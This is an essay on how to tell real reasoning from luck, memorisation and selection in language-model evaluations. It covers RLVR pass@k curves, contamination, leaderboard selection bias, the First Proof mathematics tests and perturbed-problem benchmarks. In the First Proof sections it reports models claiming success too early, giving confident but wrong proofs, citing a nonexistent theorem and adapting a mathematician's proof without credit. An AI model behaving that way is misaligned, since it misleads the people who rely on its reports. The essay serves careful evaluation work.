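Yang tested whether the crossings were real. Pass@k values for neighbouring k come from the same attempts, so they rise and fall together, and a crossing on a graph may be noise. To pass Yang's test, the trained model must be reliably ahead at some k and reliably behind at a larger one. Of nine published models tested with common limits on response length, only one passed, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine, and the graphs for all four showed a crossing, at k between 25 and 74.

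Crossings that fail this test may still be real. Yang calculates that, for one of the models, an experiment with 1,000 problems would detect a real loss only 21% of the time. Length limits also distort the curves, because base models often write longer responses and a response that is cut off counts as wrong. The trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an unreliable one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000.

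Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems with the 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts per problem. The table gives each model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

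The crossings for the two smaller models passed the test. The ProRL model lost some range on competition mathematics despite its long and varied training. The larger models showed no reliable loss.

The losses came from 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once and ProRL-1.5B never solved. ProRL-1.5B also solved about 11 problems that the base model had not. Some of the 33 losses are probably due to bad luck, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

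Training can have opposite effects on problems of equal difficulty. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems they could no longer solve after training, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and gave an answer, and more than half of the answers to a typical problem were the same wrong one. On one geometry problem, a model's reasoning identified the overlap it needed to account for but then dismissed it, and the model answered 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250 in 125 of 128 attempts.

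A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose training squares the probability of every answer and rescales them to add up to one, which favours answers that were already common. If the right answer has a probability of 10% and a single wrong answer has the other 90%, the right answer falls to 1.2%. If the wrong answers are spread over 90 alternatives with 1% each, it rises to 53%. Rewarding right answers raises both figures, but on the first problem the model may rarely give a right answer to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the losses concentrate on problems the base model solves only rarely.

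Yang also trained several models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while a version trained on written solutions had solved 24 more.

A gap of 10 to 17 problems in 3,000 could be partly due to guessing, because Yang scored only final answers. In an earlier test of the same models, the base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem and the GRPO versions about four, so the base model had many more chances to guess the right number. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the version trained on written solutions gave only about nine different answers and still scored higher.

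### Random rewards and borrowed words

Reinforcement learning can raise some models' scores on mathematics tests even when it doesn't favour correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised its score. Models from other families, such as Llama, mostly gained little or nothing. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to more frequent use of habits the Qwen model already had, such as writing out its reasoning as computer code.

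Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the cause was contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of the text of MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but it could not do this for problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

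Both explanations could be true, because a change of habits could also make a model more likely to recall a memorised answer. Either way, a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen model of that generation is poor evidence that training taught it anything. Contamination can also inflate the base model's pass@k, since a partly memorised answer may turn up once in a few hundred attempts. Many studies in this dispute, including much of the work by Yue and colleagues, use Qwen2.5 models and older tests.

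In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, after removing duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the single-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain.

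They then let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its score to 4.5%, so the timing of such words matters. The table comes from a second run with more attempts.

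| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the mixture scores about six points higher than either the base model or the trained model, which are level with each other. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model falls just short. The tie between the base and trained models would by itself suggest that training did not widen the range of problems the model can solve. Given the mixture's lead, though, the trained model's choices may be useful on problems that it no longer solves itself because its answers have become too uniform. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the mixture finds solutions the base model could never write.

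### The dispute at the end of 2026

Later results have mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues' measurements, at least for mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. The net loss was small, and the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not.

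In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the findings. They argue that training on hard problems extends the range of problems a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In mathematics, base models are already good, so the forgetting hides the gains. On unfamiliar tasks, the model has less to forget, so the gains are visible, as in ProRL's results.

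Part of their evidence is an experiment with a network that recognises images such as handwritten digits, in which they controlled which classes were rare in the first stage of training. Reinforcement on the rare classes first raised pass@k, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. But a network that guesses evenly among ten digits will be right at least once in 32 attempts 97% of the time, so pass@k here partly measures how varied the guesses are.

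*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls because the model never solves the problems it most needs to learn from, so there are no successes to reward. On this view, expanding a model's abilities requires outside help, such as ordering the problems so that the model can reach its first successes.

The answer also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 0.03% chance of solving it, so training appears to have added an ability. With ten million attempts, both models would almost certainly solve it, so training appears to have added nothing. Either way, the user gains a solution that was out of reach in practice with the base model.

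Making existing solutions likelier can also count as understanding in the working sense. If training raises a model's success rate on new problems of some kind from 1% to 90%, the model has gained a method for solving them, even if the base model could occasionally have written each solution. Researchers can test for this by measuring success rates on problems that played no part in training, but they can't infer it from crossing curves.

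Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and often from short training runs. The leading companies train much larger models for longer and do not usually release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot draw the same curves for those models.

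## Held-out tests and the choice of the best model

Developers often have many versions of a model to choose from, saved at different stages of training or made with different data and settings. Releasing the one with the highest test score is sensible, but part of that score is luck. The size of that part depends on how many versions they tried and how long the test is.

If 27 versions of a model each have a true success rate of 70% and are tested on 500 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 74%. On new questions, the version with that score would get about 70%, like the other 26.

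| Versions tried | Luck of the best, in standard errors | Inflation on 500 questions | Inflation on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |

Picking the best version inflates its score only through luck that the versions don't share. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so a test that happens to suit them raises all their scores and does not affect the choice. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation for 27 versions falls from 4.1 points to 1.8.

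In practice versions also differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer tends to pick a better model. Suppose ability and luck each contribute a standard deviation of 2 points to the scores. The best of 27 versions will score about 5.7 points above the average, but about half of that lead is luck and will disappear on a new test. The developer has found a better model but can't tell how much better without questions that played no part in the choice. The original test no longer counts as held out, even if none of its questions entered the training data.

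### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates ability from the results of paired contests. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

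"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. By its count, Google tested ten private versions between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27. Meta's total was 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for images was included. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

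To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is about what luck would produce. The site's margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points on average. A 22-point lead implies only a 53% chance of winning a vote against the lower-scored model, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

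Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report the results inconsistently. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Luck of the size seen with the identical copies would account for at most about 20 points in either case. The rest must come from real differences between the simulated versions, or from scores based on fewer votes.

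The site's operators, then called LMArena, first replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still submit dozens of versions and release whichever scores highest. According to The Decoder, the operators also disputed that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage. But if the published score includes the votes used to choose the model, it is too high on average.

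LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes a better argument, that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. If luck inflates a score by 22 points over the first 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes cut the inflation to about 11 points, and another 18,000 would instead cut it to about 2. The company, now called Arena, promised that if more than ten versions were in testing at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. It also promised to state openly that every provider may test several versions.

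New votes remove the luck, but a company still keeps any real advantage it gains by finding the version that Arena's visitors like best, which may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues therefore asked for further changes, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on the number of private versions a company can test at once, for example three.

### How much a test gives away

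Taking the highest score uses only a small part of the information in a set of test results. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a cheat who has not read them submits 1,000 random lists of answers. The best list will score about 55%. The cheat can do much better by flipping every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that each list is slightly better than chance. A majority vote of the lists on each question then gives a new list, which will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other.

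Blum and Hardt (2015) described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions. With k random answer lists and n questions, the expected score is roughly Φ(0.8·√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Developers do something similar without meaning to when they change a model after each test result and keep the changes that raise the score. Blum and Hardt proposed announcing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that developers learn almost nothing from most submissions.

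Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a more general defence in *The reusable holdout*. The researcher can reach the held-out data only through a program, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the researcher could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. Only these noisy answers use up the test, and the program stops after a fixed number of them.

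They demonstrated the problem on artificial data with 10,000 variables and random labels, where no model can do better than 50% on new cases. A researcher who kept the variables that seemed to work on both the training data and an ordinary held-out set built a model that scored about 63% on the held-out set. When the researcher could check results against the held-out set only through the program, the reported score stayed near 50%. The method has had little direct use with language models, partly because it needs training data of the same kind as the test.

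Heavy reuse seems to have damaged ImageNet, one of the most popular tests of the 2010s, less than this theory predicts. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition, and researchers compared thousands of models on the same 50,000 images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test of 10,000 images, built by following the original procedure. Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. A model that was one point better on the old test was about 1.1 points better on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, the highest-scoring models should have lost the most.

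A later study, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), attributed most of the fall to how the test's builders selected images. Recht and colleagues had asked people whether each image matched its label, and chose new images with about the same level of agreement as the old ones. But each image had only a few votes, so some of the chosen images had high agreement partly by chance and were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues found that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points they examined remained unexplained.

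The ranking probably survived because ImageNet is so large. With 50,000 images and a success rate of 75%, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high. The models also made many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation further. Tests of language models are often much smaller. If 27 equally good versions of a model each had a 50% chance of solving each of 30 competition problems in a single attempt, the best would score about 18 points too high.

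### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, also makes scores too high, but it is a different problem from selection. It can inflate a score even when only one version of the model is tested, and a larger test does not help if the whole test has leaked. Selection among equally good versions adds only a few standard errors to the score, but contamination could raise it from near zero to 100%.

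To measure contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a new version of the primary-school arithmetic test GSM8K, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write about 1,200 problems without help from a language model, and matched them to the old ones in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at nearly every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops, as one would expect from contamination. But even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so memorised answers accounted for only part of their scores.

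The results on GSM1k are dated, because models now solve nearly all problems of that kind. Researchers have since applied the same idea to harder mathematics. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, which takes questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes arXivMath, which uses a language model to turn summaries of papers into questions, and Benchmarks in Leipzig, which contains 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians.

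Using questions newer than a model's training data only partly ensures that the model hasn't already seen the answers. The next model's training data may include this year's papers, so testers have to keep replacing the questions. A new question may also closely resemble an old one, and a model with web access can look up the answer.

Keeping test problems secret also has drawbacks. FrontierMath keeps nearly all its problems private, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to some of the problems and solutions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) argues that private problems and expert marking make results hard for others to reproduce.

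Training on similar questions is a borderline case, because it involves no leaked test items. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When that share increased from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Companies that test many private versions also collect more of these questions, so selection and training can reinforce each other.

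### First Proof's trial run

The strictest current design is First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues started it because leading systems search the literature so well that a test on published results can't show whether a system solved a problem or found the solution. In February 2026 they released ten questions, from fields such as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. Each had a proof of about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

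Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that when the organisers tested public models on the ten problems, the models gave confident proofs for all of them, but only two were correct. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed. A sketch of the proof for another problem had been available on a mathematician's website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

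Companies reported better results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, after the company dropped its claim to a sixth. The model was still in training, and later versions solved problems that earlier ones had not. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google system solved six problems, as judged by a majority of the experts consulted.

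OpenAI admitted that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. A correct proof is still correct, but these results cannot show how often the model would succeed alone on a first attempt.

Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* how much work a single solution could take. They repeatedly sent models back to look for new strategies or check their own proofs, because the models often reported success too early. In one run, the model found a recent online write-up of a theorem very close to the one it needed. They suspected that another participant had posted it, and told the model to ignore anything from 2026. Possible answers to the public test had begun to appear online within a week.

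### One shot, with referees

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers had found some February solutions almost impossible to check, and in some cases it was hard to tell how much people had helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the much tighter rules that followed. Mathematicians supplied unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data, and recorded in advance what was new about each proof and how hard it was.

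The organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received the ten problems once, had 24 hours, and could search the internet but got no human help. Only publicly available models could take part, alone or inside a *harness*, a program that calls one or more models many times and checks their work. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names so that referees did not know which system had written them. Two or three of the thirty participating experts read each solution.

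A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted a revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to make it without a further check. They could not fail a correct proof for missing citations or poor writing. The organisers published the problems, solutions, reports, costs and logs afterwards, so nobody could withdraw a bad result.

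ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, gave passing answers to six problems in June. It relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also consulted models from Google and Anthropic. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave five passing answers, as did ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, and a harness from Princeton gave one. Errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from answering a seventh problem, which ChatGPT solved. Abouzaid and colleagues obtained ChatGPT's answer to that problem on a separate retry, so technical faults made the one-shot rule apply a little unevenly.

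The referees' reports contain more evidence about understanding than the scores do. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved in an earlier paper. He wrote the variant so that a system could not simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting, sometimes line by line and even with his labels. They did not properly credit him for what they adapted. Schwartz had said in advance that only a solution unlike his own would greatly impress him.

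On problem 5, about a random process with a very irregular term, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. On problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper that would have settled the question at once, but the paper contained no such theorem.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Adapting a known proof to a new setting is a method, and more than remembering an answer, but it seems to have worked only when a similar problem already had a suitable proof.

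The choice of problems may have lowered the scores slightly. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models, and no model solved any of the ten finally used. The organisers dropped two other candidates because a model had found a quick route to the answer in the literature. This removed problems that mainly tested search, but it also means the ten were not a random sample of solved research problems.

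### October, and what ten problems can establish

The third test took place in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, including GPT-6 Astra alone, a new version of ProofCouncil based partly on it, and Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3. Referees now scored correctness, writing and credit to earlier work separately. Wrong answers earned negative scores, so a system could score higher by leaving a problem blank.

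First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

The table also gives the range of true success rates consistent with each result at the 95% level. For example, a system that solves 55% of such problems would still solve at least nine out of ten in about 2.5% of tests.

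| Test | System | Solved | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | 26% to 88% |
| June | UCLA harness | 5 | $4,799 | 19% to 81% |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 19% to 81% |
| June | Princeton harness | 1 | $1,014 | 0.3% to 45% |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 | 55% to 99.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 | 35% to 93% |
| October | Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 | 0% to 31% |

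Ten problems are more than enough to rule out blind guessing, since even one correct research proof would do that. They are also enough to show that ProofCouncil is better than Humanize on problems of this kind. ProofCouncil did better on all nine problems where the two systems differed, and nine tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only 0.4% of the time.

The results are not enough to rank the two best-known entries. If ProofCouncil solved everything that GPT-6 Astra solved, they differed on only two problems, and if they were equally good, the same entry would solve both of those problems half the time. The improvement since June is also uncertain. OpenAI's entry rose from five solutions to seven, but if nothing had changed, at least seven of the 12 combined solutions would fall in October about a third of the time.

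First Proof says each system solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's count apparently includes the problem lost to the technical fault, since the referees passed only six of its solutions. The two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty, and the length limit and scoring changed.

A single run per problem also doesn't measure reliability. Repeating the test would, but experts would have to read every new proof, and marking one round already took thirty of them two days.

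One shot also means something different for a harness than for a single model, because a harness like ProofCouncil can make many attempts and discard the bad ones before it submits anything. ProofCouncil's own models decide what to discard without an answer key, so its nine solutions are a fair result for the whole system. But it cost about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and First Proof did not test GPT-6 Astra with the same budget and a simple way to choose among its own attempts. First Proof's next round is due in January 2027.

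### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark on which o3 drew attention, tries to prevent memorised answers by using unfamiliar tasks. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions, and the player has to work out even the goal by experiment. To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. The leading models scored below 1% when the test was released, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026).

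By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the unpublished games in the standard set-up and 99.9% on the same games in an adapted one. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses OpenAI's own tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long histories. ARC Prize reports both scores because the first allows a fair comparison between companies and the second measures what a model can do with the tools designed for it.

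The adapted set-up did not win by allowing more searching. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, and the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted set-up on games it solved in both. In one adapted run, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. More likely, the standard set-up made the model lose track of what it had already worked out. That is a real limitation, but it differs from failing to discover the rules.

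Choosing the best of several settings explains little of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize ran the adapted set-up at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. In the standard set-up they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a score from that set-up means little unless the effort level is also given. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

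The gap between the two set-ups remained in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra would rank first by best published score, but it is behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

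## Altering the problem and checking the reasoning

Tests with new problems and expert referees are slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to change the numbers, wording or structure of a problem that a model has already solved, and see whether the model can solve this *altered problem* too. A model that has a method for that kind of problem should still succeed, but one that solved the original by luck usually will not.

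Suppose a guesser has a 20% chance of solving any problem, as on a multiple-choice test with five options, and a solver with a method has a 90% chance. The guesser has a 0.2^5, or 0.03%, chance of solving five independent variants, and the solver has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance. Passing all five therefore favours a method over guessing by about 1,800 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 for a single problem. Selecting from many guessers is also unlikely to produce a perfect score. Among 300 guessers, about 60 would solve the original problem, but there is only a 9% chance that any of them would pass all five variants.

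These figures hold only if the variants are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the guesser adds up all the numbers in the question, and there is a 20% chance that this method gives the right answer. If it does, it also works on every variant with the same structure. The guesser then passes all five variants 20% of the time, and the ratio falls from 1,800 to about 3. Variants are also linked if the right option is always in the same position, or if all share a confusing phrase that makes a good solver fail. Five variants with the same structure can rule out luck and a memorised answer, but to rule out a shortcut, the tester needs a variant on which it gives the wrong answer.

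### What to change

The counting problem from the first section can illustrate the main kinds of change. The task was to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are multiples of 3 or 5, and the answer was 467. The simplest change is to replace 3 and 5 with other numbers, such as 7 and 11, which makes the answer 220. A model that has only memorised 467 will get the new version wrong.

The tester can also add an irrelevant detail, for instance that the last hundred numbers are printed in red. The answer is still 467. A model that subtracts something for the red numbers was probably using every number in the question, whether or not it was relevant.

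The most revealing change makes the old method fail. A model may have learned to add the two counts and subtract the multiples of the product, which works for 3 and 5 because they have no common factor. For 4 and 6, the numbers counted twice are the multiples of 12, not 24, so the right answer is 250 + 166 − 83 = 333, but the learned rule gives 375. As when the trap was moved off centre in the trap-tube experiments, the shortcut and the right method now give different results. An answer of 375 also shows which mistake the model made, which a lower score alone would not.

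Any of these changes can also make a problem harder for a solver with a good method. Larger numbers require more arithmetic, for example, and a problem that the usual method can't solve may need a longer solution. A drop in the score is evidence of a missing method only if the tester can distinguish that cause from added difficulty and chance.

### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

The best-known test of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with variable names and numbers. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. The table gives four models' average scores.

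| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models, including o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

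Changing names and numbers has produced only weak evidence of fragile reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the variation among the 50 tests as a sign of it, but Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that chance could explain most of the differences. If a model has an 81% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on tests of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.9. Chance could also explain its drop from 85% to 81%, since the 85% comes from just 100 questions.

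Most of the models scored lower on the new versions, which looks like more than luck. But they all answered the same 100 original questions, so 25 small drops are much weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be. Ivanova and colleagues also pointed out that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder. The scores of the leading 2024 models barely changed, so memorised answers can't explain much of their original scores.

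Chance cannot explain the drops of 19 to 67 points after the irrelevant statement, but what they mean is less clear. School problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a reader who expects every detail to matter might decide that the small kiwis don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people, so it is unknown how much of the drop is specific to language models. Still, a model that can work out 44 + 58 + 88 but then subtracts five kiwis for being small has at best a method that works only on questions without irrelevant details.

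### When the old method fails

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and compared two altered versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one. They kept the edits small but changed the answer each time, so a model could not score by repeating the original answer.

OpenAI's o1-mini solved about 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 91% to 78%. With 279 problems, o1-mini's drop of 16.5 points is about six standard errors, so it is clearly not luck, whereas most of the drops GSM-Symbolic reports for problems with new numbers could be.

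Some of the drop must come from added difficulty, because a problem that defeats the standard method is often harder for people too. The wrong answers are better evidence, because Huang and colleagues found that in some of them the model had applied the original method without checking whether it still fitted. Showing a model the original problem and its solution made this worse. A model that had memorised a method rather than an answer would pass any number of variants with new numbers. In the working sense, what it memorised is a method for a narrower kind of problem than the tester had in mind. But o1-mini solved more than three-quarters of the hard versions, so it often noticed the change or had a more general method.

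Testers who compare an original problem with an altered one also need to know how much the score varies when nothing changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same output twice. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other users' requests the computer is handling. If a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything after that word may be different. The paper cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points between supposedly identical runs. A single run on each version is therefore not enough to measure a small drop in score.

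### Altered tests in 2026

The leading models already scored about 95% on GSM-Symbolic in 2024, so changing the numbers in its problems can no longer separate them. Newer tests use less familiar material or change more of the problem. Joshi and colleagues report that models often failed on paraphrased or reordered instructions, even when they seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording. They argue that testers should sample many attempts on many wordings, because one fixed answer to one fixed prompt hides both abilities and weaknesses.

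*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates variants of problems automatically. As in the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from examples. A language model writes each rule as a program and writes a second program that reverses it, and a computer checks that the second program recovers every input. Once a rule passes, another model writes new inputs for it, including unusual and more complex ones. The testers can also replace the symbols to see whether a solver depends on familiar ones.

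One rule rearranges a list of n symbols by moving the symbol in position i to position i × k, wrapping from the end of the list back to the start. Here k is the smallest whole number from 2 to n − 1 that shares no factor with n except 1, so for 14 symbols k is 3. On a representative part of the benchmark, the best of 14 models scored 39.8% and people scored 68.5%.

Ma and colleagues describe this as a fundamental deficiency in abstract reasoning, but their method of checking the problems leaves some doubt. They prove that a rule that passes the check gives exactly one output for each input, which does not guarantee that the examples identify the rule. If every example had 14 symbols, "multiply the position by 3" would fit them all, but a new list of 15 symbols would need k = 2. A solver could then find a rule that fits every example and still get the answer wrong, which may partly explain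 why people also missed almost a third.

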